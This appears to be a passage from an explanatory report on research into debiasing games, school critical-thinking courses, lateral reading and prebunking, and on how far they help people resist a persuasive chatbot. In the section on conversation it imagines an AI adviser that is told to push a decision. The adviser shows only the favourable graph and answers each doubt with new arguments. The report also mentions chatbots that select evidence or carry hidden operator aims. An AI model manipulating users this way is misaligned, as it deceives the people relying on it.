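| Representativeness: judging how likely something is by how typical it looks | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

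The first game reduced overall bias scores by 46 per cent immediately and 35 per cent after eight weeks, while the video reduced them by 19 and 20 per cent. In the second experiment, the game's advantage was smaller and was no longer statistically significant at the follow-up.

The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. In the first experiment, both groups began at about 35 out of 100 on a test of telling the biases apart. Video viewers rose to 69 and game players to 59. The players still reduced their own bias more, so an instructor who judged the training by whether students could name a bias would have chosen the less effective method for reducing it.

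The researchers also tested near transfer by measuring six forms of confirmation bias, only three of which the game had taught. Immediately after the game, bias fell about equally on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught forms (0.79). After eight weeks, the reductions were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught forms, but these did not differ reliably once the researchers allowed for people's starting scores. The benefit extended beyond the exact puzzles in the game, although the new puzzles were still part of a test of the same general kind.

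These effect sizes probably overstate the benefit of the training. Everyone either watched a video or played a game, so there was no untrained group to show how much people improve just by taking a similar test again. The game also took about twice as long as the video. Yoon and colleagues later compared 277 people who played the second game, watched someone else play it, saw the video or had no training. Watching someone else play reduced bias more than retaking the test without training, so practice does not explain all of the improvement.

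People in these experiments also knew that someone was examining their judgement. To answer Kahneman, researchers needed to test people who had no reason to connect the task with the training.

### The race that students should have abandoned

Sellier and colleagues ran such a test at HEC Paris, a French business school. The school offered students on three graduate programmes a free session that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and 316 of the 318 students signed up. They chose from sessions spread over 20 days and played *The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* for 80 to 100 minutes in a computer room.

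In one of their ordinary courses, the students worked on a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody suggested that the two were connected. Some students happened to do the case after playing the game (the trained group) and others before (the untrained group). After the researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case already, 290 remained, of whom 182 were trained and 108 untrained.

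The case was a modified version of "Carter Racing", an exercise modelled on NASA's fatal decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a certain loss. The story and the payoffs favoured racing if engine failure was unlikely.

The data did not support that assumption. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, which formed no clear pattern on their own. A second showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold weather on race day. Those who decided from the first graph alone that temperature did not matter, and then considered the prize money, would probably race.

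Among untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of trained students. The training therefore seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, but most trained students still chose the wrong option.

Trained students took the case an average of 18 days after the game. Of the 125 who took it within 11 days, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of the 57 who took it after 43 to 52 days. This difference could be due to chance, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect was no weaker after the longer delay. But the long-delay group's rate was only 9 percentage points below that of the untrained students, a gap too small to be reliable with 57 students, so the evidence that the benefit lasted six weeks is weak.

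### Why some reports say 29 per cent

According to the published text of the 2019 article, trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option. The same figure appears in an earlier manuscript (*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*), the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, and the 2024 article by Sellier and colleagues. But the abstract on the journal's website, under the title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, now gives 19 per cent.

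The results show that 19 per cent is correct. The proportion who raced fell from 72.2 to 58.8 per cent, a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or 18.6 per cent of the original proportion. For a 29 per cent reduction, only about 51 per cent of trained students could have chosen to race. The manuscript and the published article give the same percentages for both groups, so the correction affects only the summary.

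### What the written reasons add

Students also had to justify their decisions in writing. Two people who did not know which students had been trained sorted the statements into reasons for racing, reasons against it and neutral remarks.

Trained students gave an average of 1.45 reasons for racing, compared with 2.07 among untrained students. They gave slightly more reasons against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but this difference could be due to chance. The smaller number of reasons for racing statistically accounted for the effect of training on the decision. Sellier and colleagues conclude that the game made students less inclined to build a case for the option they already favoured. They also acknowledge that students may have decided first and found their reasons afterwards.

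The game may instead have made students more cautious about everything. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but differences in confidence did not explain the effect on racing. That is only an indirect check. Withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one, so the case could not show whether trained students had learned to judge the evidence or had become more cautious in general, like the imaginary students in Course A who rejected good and bad messages alike. A second case, in which the data favoured racing, would have separated the two explanations. Bishop and colleagues had the same worry about an earlier trial of their class, and added checks for general scepticism to the trial they published.

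### Who trained first, and how far the skill had to travel

Students chose their own sessions instead of being assigned to train before or after the case, and those who trained early may have been better organised or more careful. Trained students did score slightly higher on a three-question test of whether people check their intuitive answers, averaging 2.44 correct compared with 2.18. The untrained group also included 22 students who had signed up for training but never came.

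Sellier and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They first controlled for that test, grades, work experience, gender and command of English, and the effect remained. They then compared only students who trained shortly before the case with those who trained shortly after it, since people who book sessions a day or two apart should be similar.

| Students compared | Number | Trained students who raced | Untrained students who raced |
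|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Trained within 3 days of the case | 94 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Trained within 2 days | 75 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Trained within 1 day | 50 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

The gap grew as the groups became more alike, whereas it should have shrunk if careful students had simply trained earlier. The last comparison included so few students, though, that the true difference could be anything from 6 to 54 points.

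These narrower comparisons also avoid a problem with the full sample. The training sessions ran for only 20 days, so any class with students who took the case 43 days or more after training must have taken it after all the sessions had ended. By then, the only untrained students in the class were those who had missed their session. The long-delay group's results therefore depend on comparing them with students from other classes, who may have differed in other ways. The narrower comparisons are better evidence that training worked, but they cover only the first few days after it.

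Between the training and the test, the subject changed from corporate fraud to motor racing, the place from a computer room to a classroom, and the task from short problems to a single decision with written reasons. Students also had to remember the lesson without a prompt, which earlier training had rarely got people to do. But they were still at the same school, working alone on an exercise with a right answer, and nobody lost money over a wrong one. The paper calls this a field setting, but it is very different from making a decision at work or at home.

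### Weaker results elsewhere

*Battling bias* (Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen, 2017) used a Sherlock Holmes game to examine what a game adds to training. At Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, the researchers divided 80 people into four groups. Two groups followed a murder investigation in the game, and two read the same story as text. In each pair, one group had lessons from a Hercule Poirot character on questioning first impressions and looking for evidence against a theory. Everyone then followed a second murder investigation without lessons, and afterwards worked on some unrelated short problems.

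The game was no more effective than the text, although the game took about four hours and the text about two. This casts doubt on the idea that games are especially effective. In the earlier comparisons, the videos used different examples from the games and offered no practice, and either difference could explain why people learned less from the videos.

The lessons reduced the attribution error during the second murder story but not on the short, unrelated problems. For confirmation bias, trained people's share of biased answers on the short problems fell from 62 to 45 per cent, while untrained people's stayed at 68. The lessons made no reliable difference to confirmation bias during the story. Poos and colleagues suggest that the story's rich detail may have made it too hard to resist confirming a theory, though with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest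 effect. If their explanation is right, people may also struggle to use the skill in an absorbing conversation.

More studies have found lasting benefits on tests like those used in training. In the review by Korteling and colleagues, most of the relevant experiments found that games still reduced bias after weeks or months, and playing twice sometimes made the benefit last longer. But 11 of the 12 studies used games or videos, often aimed at the same few biases, so they give less support to debiasing in general than 12 studies of more varied methods and biases would. As evidence of transfer, the reviewers accepted only unannounced tests of behaviour in realistic conditions that differed from those in training, and only the business-school experiment met this standard. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

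A larger review gives a better estimate of the average benefit. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies they could combine, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups, which means the average trained student does better than about 60 per cent of untrained students.

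This is much smaller than the effects in the game experiments, though those experiments compared people with their own earlier scores. The review also found representativeness hard to overcome, while in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment that bias fell the most. All the trials had flaws or gaps in reporting that could have distorted their results, and the reviewers could not say whether the benefit extends beyond the classroom. The University of Queensland's claim in *Change my mind* (2025) that training can reverse erroneous thinking goes beyond what these data support.

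Professionals seem to benefit as well as students, at least in the short term. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 118 master's students and 71 people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The training was a lecture and a group exercise, lasting about 40 minutes in total. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. But participants answered these questions straight after the session, in much the same form as before it, and there was no untrained group. The study also does not repeat the Paris experiment, because it used Carter Racing as the group exercise instead of as a hidden test.

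### What a conversation adds

The Paris experiment resembles a persuasive conversation more than an ordinary quiz does. The students had no warning that their judgement was being tested. The story led them towards one answer, and the evidence against it was easy to overlook. They also had to make a decision themselves, which is harder than naming a bias in someone else's decision.

But the students in Paris had both graphs in front of them and no one to argue with, so the case didn't test Kahneman's warning about the heat of an argument. An AI adviser instructed to get the team to race could show only the first graph and say, truthfully, that it reveals no clear link between temperature and engine failure. If a student still worried about the cold, the AI could offer a technical explanation, or bring up the prize money and see whether that worked better. A student reading the printed case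 has to overcome a misleading first impression only once, while an AI in conversation can respond to each doubt with a new reason to ignore it.

The students' written reasons raise another doubt about whether the training would help against a chatbot. Trained students differed mainly in giving fewer arguments for the option they favoured. That helps when people are persuading themselves, but a chatbot supplies the arguments for them. To resist, they need to find objections to what it tells them and ask what it has left out. The game might help with this because it teaches players to look for evidence against an idea, but in Paris the trained students did not produce reliably more arguments against racing than the untrained students.

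## Critical thinking lessons in school trials

The debiasing games took an hour or two and mostly taught people to question their own first impressions. Schools can spend a whole term on critical thinking and can also teach pupils to judge what other people tell them, which is closer to what someone talking to a chatbot has to do. Researchers have evaluated two such programmes, one in East Africa and one in India, in randomised trials with thousands of pupils, and retested the pupils months later.

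### Learning to question health claims

In 2016 researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda either to teach a course called Informed Health Choices or to carry on as usual. The first results were published in 2017, and *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) added results from a year later. Children aged 10 to 12 took the course in nine 80-minute lessons, based on a comic book whose characters learn to examine claims about medical treatments. The children learned, for example, that one person's experience is a poor basis for such a claim, that a popular or long-used treatment may still not work, and that a fair test compares similar groups of people. The first point applies directly to the student who thinks a supplement is helping with sleep.

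The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two on each of the 12 concepts in the course. Children needed 13 correct answers to pass and would have got about nine by guessing.

The team later wrote a shorter course for secondary schools, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine concepts. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined trials of the course in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students, whose average age was nearly 16. Students passed the test if they answered at least 9 of 18 questions correctly.

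| Trial and time of test | Passed, with lessons | Passed, without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69.0% | 26.8% |
| Primary, one year later | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58.1% | 25.7% |
| Secondary, one year later | 52.6% | 28.7% |

Most of the advantage was still there after a year. In the primary schools it shrank because the untaught children improved more than the taught ones, and Nsangi and colleagues could not explain why. Only 62 per cent of the children enrolled in the taught schools took the second test, compared with 45 per cent in the other schools. Among those who took it, the taught children scored about 17 percentage points higher on average. Under a deliberately pessimistic assumption about the children who missed it, the difference was still 6 points.

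These results are for near transfer. The researchers wrote the tests, and the questions were about health treatments, like the lessons. Two questions in the Ugandan test went slightly further and covered a concept the course had left out, that a change that goes along with a treatment may have some other cause. A year later, 36 per cent of taught children answered both correctly, compared with 27 per cent of untaught children. On the unreliability of personal experience, which the course did cover, the figures were 52 and 27 per cent.

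The taught concept with the smallest gain was that people who stand to benefit may make misleading claims, which is the concept that matters most when an adviser has a hidden aim. Among taught children, 47 per cent answered both questions on it correctly, compared with 37 per cent of untaught children. The secondary course did not include this concept.

### Using the lessons outside the test

The Ugandan results were weaker when the researchers asked about everyday life, where no test reminds pupils to think about health claims. After a year, 54 per cent of children who had taken the lessons said they had thought about what the last treatment claim they heard was based on, compared with 49 per cent of those who had not. That difference could be due to chance.

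Chesire and colleagues used a more demanding measure with ten randomly chosen students from each school. Each student had to recall a health claim from the past week, identify what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Among those who got the earlier steps right, 62 per cent of taught students judged the claim's reliability correctly, compared with 42 per cent of untaught students. Among all who attempted the exercise, including the many who did not get the earlier steps right, about 23 per cent of taught students and 12 per cent of untaught students completed every step correctly.

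The lessons nearly doubled the success rate on claims that students had met in their own lives, but more than three-quarters of the taught students still failed. Even so, 88 per cent of those who had taken the course said they had used what they learned. The researchers found no substantial difference between the groups in the reasons students gave for following or ignoring health advice.

The lessons had at least one unwelcome side effect. About half of the teachers said they had seen students rely on the unreliable claims that the course used as examples. The students had apparently remembered the claims but forgotten why they were unreliable.

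### From health rumours to election rumours

The trial in Bihar, India's poorest state, tested whether lessons on one subject would help pupils with another. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency to recruit 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In half the villages, pupils had four 90-minute sessions on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. In the rest, pupils had the same number of sessions on conversational English, so both groups got extra teaching and the chance to earn a certificate.

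The misinformation course covered how to check a source, why to pause before sharing a message, and biases such as confirmation bias. In the last session, pupils acted out a family dinner where a child must respond to a parent who repeats a false rumour.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked pupils to rate the accuracy of eight health stories, four true and four false. The false ones included claims that cow urine cures COVID-19 and that exorcism treats snake bites. The course had discussed only two of the eight. About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and one parent or guardian of each. They also asked about political stories that had gone viral during the 2024 general election, after the lessons had ended.

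| Ability measured | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils telling true health stories from false | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Pupils telling true political stories from false | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Pupils telling reliable sources from unreliable | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents telling true health stories from false | Not tested | 0.27 |

The figures are differences from the English group, measured in standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the course moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile.

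The political result is the best evidence in these trials that training can carry over to a new subject. Taught pupils rejected more false political stories than the English group did and believed true ones about as often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all political stories. Soon after the course, they had also been slightly more doubtful of true health stories, but this effect was no longer detectable four months later.

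There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The true health stories were familiar facts that nearly all the pupils believed, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A pupil could become suspicious of every unfamiliar claim and still accept those. The course avoided party politics, but it used the scapegoating of minorities as an example of bias. The subject changed, but pupils still heard a short statement read aloud and were asked whether it was accurate. Nobody defended the false stories or answered the pupils' doubts.

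Pupils who took the critical thinking lessons did no better than the English group on questions about the biases the lessons covered. As with the debiasing games and videos, a quiz on definitions would have been a poor measure of whether the training worked.

The course was also less successful at changing what pupils did. The researchers invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help dispel rumours in a crisis, and asked them to choose between subscriptions to a newspaper and an entertainment magazine. The course had no overall effect on these choices, although it had some effect among boys.

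Parents who never attended a class gained about as much on health stories as their children did. The researchers suggest that parents may have learned from homework and handouts. They could not reliably detect effects on other things they asked parents about, so families may have passed on facts about particular remedies more than a general skill.

Amar and colleagues warn that the course might not work as well elsewhere. Only 19 per cent of the pupils used the internet, and a well-run course from a trusted agency was a rare opportunity in these villages. The researchers also hired the misinformation and English teachers separately, so better teaching could explain part of the difference.

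### Does more time help?

An earlier Indian trial gave adults much less instruction. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person media literacy training during the 2019 election, in an experiment with 1,224 participants, and found no detectable effect. Amar and colleagues argue that many earlier lessons failed because they were too short, some lasting only minutes. In Bihar, pupils seemed to need at least two sessions to benefit, though the researchers note that pupils who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped.

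The comparison between the two Indian trials is suggestive, but they differed in much more than course length. One involved adults in the middle of an election campaign, and the other involved schoolchildren learning about health. Neither trial randomly assigned people to shorter and longer versions of the same course.

Across a wider range of courses, longer ones did not have larger effects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports the results of a 2015 meta-analysis of critical thinking instruction by Abrami and colleagues. The average effect was 0.66 standard deviations for courses of up to two days and 0.23 for courses of more than a semester. Only 13 results came from the shortest courses, and the differences by length were not statistically significant. Students in short courses may also face an easier test, if teachers cover one narrow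 skill and test it straight away. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't prove that short courses work better, but it is evidence against the idea that extra hours alone produce a larger benefit.

There is also little evidence on which teaching methods make the benefit last. The Informed Health Choices team surveyed 326 systematic reviews of teaching strategies, and only 21 reported whether students retained what they had learned. Practice tests were one of the few methods that seemed to help.

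### General principles or a subject

The meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues also compared courses that teach critical thinking as its own subject with courses that teach it within another subject, such as history or biology.

| Type of course | Average effect |
|---|---|
| General principles only, with no particular subject | 0.26 |
| A subject, with the principles of critical thinking pointed out | 0.29 |
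| A subject, with the principles left implicit | 0.23 |
| General principles combined with either kind of subject teaching | 0.38 |

The combined approach had the largest average effect, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The average effect differed more clearly by the type of skill measured, at 0.30 for general critical thinking and 0.57 for critical thinking within a specific subject. Nobody tested this difference for significance, but Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict it.

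*How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, from the American teachers' union AFT, likewise argues that what counts as effective thinking varies by field. The African course taught pupils what a fair comparison of treatments is, which is some of the knowledge they need in one such field.

College seems to improve critical thinking even without special courses. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel analysed 71 research reports spanning 48 years and estimated that four years of college take a student from the 50th to the 72nd percentile in critical thinking skills, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2015). Some of that gain may come from growing older. Adding instruction in general critical thinking did not produce larger gains in the long run, and nursing students, whose programmes have to teach it, improved no more than others.

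This makes it less likely that a general course in thinking, added to an ordinary education, would prepare people for whatever a chatbot might argue. It is still consistent with the results from Uganda and Bihar, where researchers tested whether pupils could use particular ideas they had been taught.

### Leaving the page

One method, lateral reading, requires much less knowledge from the reader. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* defines it as leaving an unfamiliar website to search the wider web before giving the site one's attention. Researchers took the method from professional fact-checkers. Suppose a pupil lands on a smart-looking site called the Sleep Research Council, with graphs, references and pictures of people in white coats. To read laterally, the pupil would open a new tab, search for the organisation's name and perhaps discover that a supplement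 company funds it.

The group tested lessons in lateral reading across an urban school district, assigning whole classes at random. Pupils who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content. In Education Week (2023), a researcher describes what appears to be the same trial, in Lincoln, Nebraska, and reports that pupils nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with those in ordinary classes. The article also mentions a Canadian study in which pupils' use of techniques such as lateral reading rose sixfold after seven hours of teaching. How much these multiples mean depends on the starting point. For example, a rise from 2 to 12 per cent is sixfold but still leaves most pupils not using the technique.

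In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 pupils who took a course called CTRL-F. Only 316 of them could be compared with a control group, which consisted of 287 pupils who had the same teachers but were in classes that did not take the course. The researchers concluded that the course made pupils more likely to prefer lateral reading and to use it.

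Lateral reading may transfer well between subjects because the procedure stays the same. A pupil can look up who runs a website about vaccines or tax without understanding either subject. The Education Week article calls it hubris to rely instead on school biology to evaluate scientific reports on virology.

### When the chatbot supplies the evidence too

Lateral reading saves effort because readers can judge a source once instead of judging each of its claims. A pupil who discovers that a supplement company is behind a site can close it without checking any of its graphs. Lateral reading saves much less effort with a chatbot. Users usually know which company made it, but that helps little in judging a particular answer, because the same chatbot can be right about one question and wrong about the next.

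The habit also depends on the website looking unfamiliar. A chatbot that someone uses every day looks familiar even when it answers questions on a subject it handles badly or when its operator has given it a hidden aim.

If the student with the supplement asks the chatbot for proof and it describes a clinical trial, the claim and the evidence still come from one source, even though asking can feel like checking. The CTRL-F course taught pupils to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. The last two skills can still help here, because the student can look elsewhere to see whether the trial exists and read what it found.

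Even this may not be enough if the chatbot has chosen its evidence selectively, as the AI told to be truthful did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. A student who looked up four real trials and found that the chatbot had described them correctly could miss a fifth that found no benefit. Doing a new search for whether the supplement works, and looking for a review of all the trials, would be safer than following only the chatbot's references. But search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, so the student may end up reading another AI's answer.

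Some common advice to pupils skips these steps. An opinion article in Education Week (2024) criticises guidance from Washington state that tells students to "critically evaluate" chatbot responses, comparing it to telling learner drivers to be careful without teaching them to signal or check their blind spots. It also questions a professor's advice to be doubtful when something "sounds fishy", since students are at school because they do not yet know enough to notice.

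Teachers can already use lessons that fill this gap, such as Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, in which pupils learn how chatbots produce information and then use lateral reading to investigate what a chatbot has told them. But this is a lesson plan, and as of 2026 no known trial has taught pupils lateral reading or general critical thinking and then measured whether they judged AI answers better. The closest studies, such as *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), test short lessons about AI itself. Research on courses for teachers has a similar gap. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for AI literacy training among educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

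## Prebunking games, videos and chatbots

The courses in Uganda and Bihar took weeks, and few adults will take one like them. Prebunking aims for some of the same benefit in minutes or seconds. It has also reached far more people than the school trials. More than a million people have played the game Bad News, and Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions.

### One round of Bad News and one short video

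In Bad News, a free browser game, the player becomes a "fake news tycoon" who sets up a news site and tries to gain followers and credibility. Each of the six levels covers one technique: posing as someone else, stirring up emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling (provoking people to get attention).

In the conspiracy level, the player sees Twitter-style posts and decides which to publish. For example, one option might report that the price of Bitcoin has fallen, while another hints that a few rich bankers are behind it. Publishing the hint gains the player followers. If the player chooses the factual report, the game encourages them to try the conspiracy theory instead. Players earn a badge for each technique, and the whole game takes about 15 minutes. The jokey fake posts are the weakened dose of misinformation, and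 the designers hope that players who have invented a secret plot to win followers will notice when others do it.

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested a 19-second video advertisement on Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. It warned them that posts may try to manipulate their emotions, and gave the example of an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer".

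Between one and ten days later, users who had watched at least half of the video could answer a one-question poll about another invented headline. Of those who answered, 59.6 per cent correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2 per cent of a control group. In a second poll five months later, the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 per cent. The researchers also describe an earlier randomised study on YouTube, in which similar videos improved recognition of the technique by about 5 to 10 per cent within a day.

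The Instagram result is less secure than the 21-point gap suggests. The control group did worse than chance on a poll with only two answers, and the result may depend heavily on that one headline. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers also had to reach about 45,000 users who had watched the video and 188,000 who had not. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to respond, perhaps because people who sit through a video about manipulation are already more interested in the subject. True random assignment would have dealt with this, but Instagram's advertising system does not allow it.

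Van der Linden and colleagues describe recognition as only a first step towards resistance, and they did not measure what people believed. The poll used a single manipulative headline, so a user who saw emotional manipulation in every headline would have answered correctly.

### Judging better or trusting less

Tests of Bad News have usually asked people to rate the reliability of several headlines before and after playing. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported a randomised experiment with 198 people in which players became more suspicious of misleading headlines, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The headlines did not appear in the game, so players had learned something they could apply to new examples.

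Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, examined whether players had become better at telling true news from false or just more suspicious of news in general. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using a method that separates these effects. The method pairs every true headline with every false one and calculates how often a person rates the true one higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

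Suppose a player rates two true headlines 6 and 4 out of 7, and two false ones 5 and 2. The true headline has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false headline, so the score is 0.75. After the game, the player rates every headline one point lower. The average rating for false headlines falls from 3.5 to 2.5, which looks like progress, but the score is still 0.75.

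Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a pattern much like this. The table shows the average changes between the first and second tests, in standard deviations.

| What changed | People who played the game | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Tendency to call any headline false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The difference in discernment could be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a slight harm to a moderate benefit of almost 0.4. The increase in suspicion was statistically significant.

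The choice of headlines can create the appearance of a benefit. In the first study of Bad News, the true headlines covered events so widely reported that hardly anyone doubted them, before or after the game. As with the familiar health facts in Bihar, the study was therefore unlikely to detect whether the training made people more suspicious of true information. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2020 experiment in four loosely coordinated studies with more true tweets. Players believed both false and true tweets less, by the same or nearly the same amount.

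The researchers behind Bad News responded by adding an exercise in which players rated posts and then learned whether they had been right (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). In the first experiment, 191 people rated posts again a week later. Compared with people who had only played the game, those who received feedback rated false posts 0.56 standard deviations lower and true posts 1.03 standard deviations higher. But only three of the 12 posts were true, so the larger figure is based on very few examples.

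Feedback had a much smaller effect among people who played the public version of the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports the results of one such test, which had 2,558 players and measured discernment separately from suspicion. Discernment improved by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback, a gain that Seabrooke and colleagues regard as negligible, and showed no reliable change without it. Suspicion increased in both groups, but less with feedback (0.16 compared with 0.35). Feedback still seems a sensible addition, because players who learn that a headline they doubted was true have a reason to be less suspicious next time.

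A second reply disputed the critics' conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, also separating discernment from suspicion, and found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis, which covered far fewer studies.

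Two months after that analysis appeared online, Seabrooke and colleagues published a new test of Bad News with 150 Indian nationals. An earlier Indian study had found an unusually large improvement in discernment, but it had used different headlines before and after the game, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave half their participants the sets in the opposite order and found no improvement, with an average score of 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 but not a very small one, each test included only two true headlines, and there was no control group.

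Even the game's supporters have found that its effect depends on which headlines are tested. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested 968 players with two sets of headlines in alternating order. Playing the game made people 0.20 standard deviations more suspicious of the false headlines in one set, but had no detectable effect on how suspicious they were of those in the other.

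The larger analysis is the better guide to prebunking's average effect, and it is evidence against the idea that prebunking generally causes distrust. It doesn't show that every game works, and the evidence that Bad News improves discernment without feedback is still weak. One possible reason is that honest writers use some of the same techniques. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarised. Someone who treats strong emotion or an attack on an opponent as a sign of falsehood will therefore reject some true reports. They would also reject a chatbot's accurate but alarming warning about a medicine.

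### Avoiding a bad source and resisting it

In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested whether prebunking affects what people choose to read as well as what they believe. Half of their 3,007 American participants read about how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to dispute the dangers of smoking, and were warned that others use the same tactic on climate change and genetically modified (GM) food. The rest read about an airline.

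Everyone then saw four headlines on each subject, two citing real experts and two citing people without relevant expertise, and chose one they would read. On climate change, 73.4 per cent of the inoculated participants chose a reliable headline, compared with 63.6 per cent of the others. On GM food, the figures were 61.3 and 57.3 per cent.

The improvement came mainly from people avoiding unreliable headlines. Inoculated people said they were less likely to click on each of the four unreliable headlines, but their interest in the reliable ones hardly changed. They became slightly less likely to click on a reliable headline about 90 Nobel laureates who vouched for the safety of GM food, and rated it as less accurate. The researchers suggest that the laureates may have looked like another group of fake experts.

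Next, participants read a misleading article on either climate change or GM food. Both articles described a petition by supposed experts, the tactic that the inoculation had explained. On a four-point scale, the article reduced the accuracy of uninoculated people's beliefs by 0.087 points for climate change and 0.115 for GM food. Among inoculated people, the drops were 0.054 and 0.064. These were about two-fifths smaller, but the differences could be due to chance.

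At the end, 92.8 per cent of the inoculated participants could still name the tactic of using fake experts, but knowing about it had not made them immune to an article that used it.

Readers also have more trouble avoiding a dubious expert in a chatbot's reply than in a list of headlines, because they see the expert's name and the argument together.

### How far the protection spreads

The main evidence that inoculation protects people against arguments it did not cover is Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of about half a century of research. But those arguments attacked the same belief as the ones it did cover, so this is evidence of fairly narrow transfer.

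Protection on one subject can sometimes extend to another. Chun and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which messages about unprotected sex also helped young adults resist arguments in favour of binge drinking. But health campaigns warn young people about both behaviours, so participants may have seen them as parts of the same lesson. The inoculation against fake experts cannot show whether protection carries over between subjects, because it mentioned both climate change and GM food.

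*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false claims in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. The inoculation did not help them spot false claims in favour of taking action, or recognise true claims on either side. A general skill in judging evidence should have helped with claims on both sides, so people may instead have learned something about the kind of message they were expecting.

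There also seems to be a trade-off between how many techniques a treatment covers and how long its effects last. Van der Linden and colleagues report that short treatments covering one technique have narrower effects than those covering several, but that these effects last longer because the treatments are easier to remember. Someone may therefore remember a 19-second warning about emotional language for months, but it may be no help against a chatbot that presents a long list of selected facts in neutral language.

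### How quickly it fades, and what boosters do

A 2025 study by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 Americans in five experiments. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary for animal advocates, reports that the effects of all three formats fell fastest in the first few days. Some participants received a booster after about ten days.

| Format | Without a booster | With a booster |
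|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | Weaker after about 30 days, and no longer conclusive | Still present at 30 days, but not reliably stronger than without one |
| Bad News | No longer detectable by day 9 | A shortened game seemed to help, but the difference could be due to chance |
| Video on emotional manipulation | Still present after 30 days | A reminder of how to spot manipulation kept the full effect; repeating the video, or only its warning, kept about 86 per cent |

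A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one lasting almost two minutes. But the experiments did not compare the formats directly on equal terms. The game study was smaller than planned because many people dropped out, and in one experiment up to 60 per cent had left by day 30.

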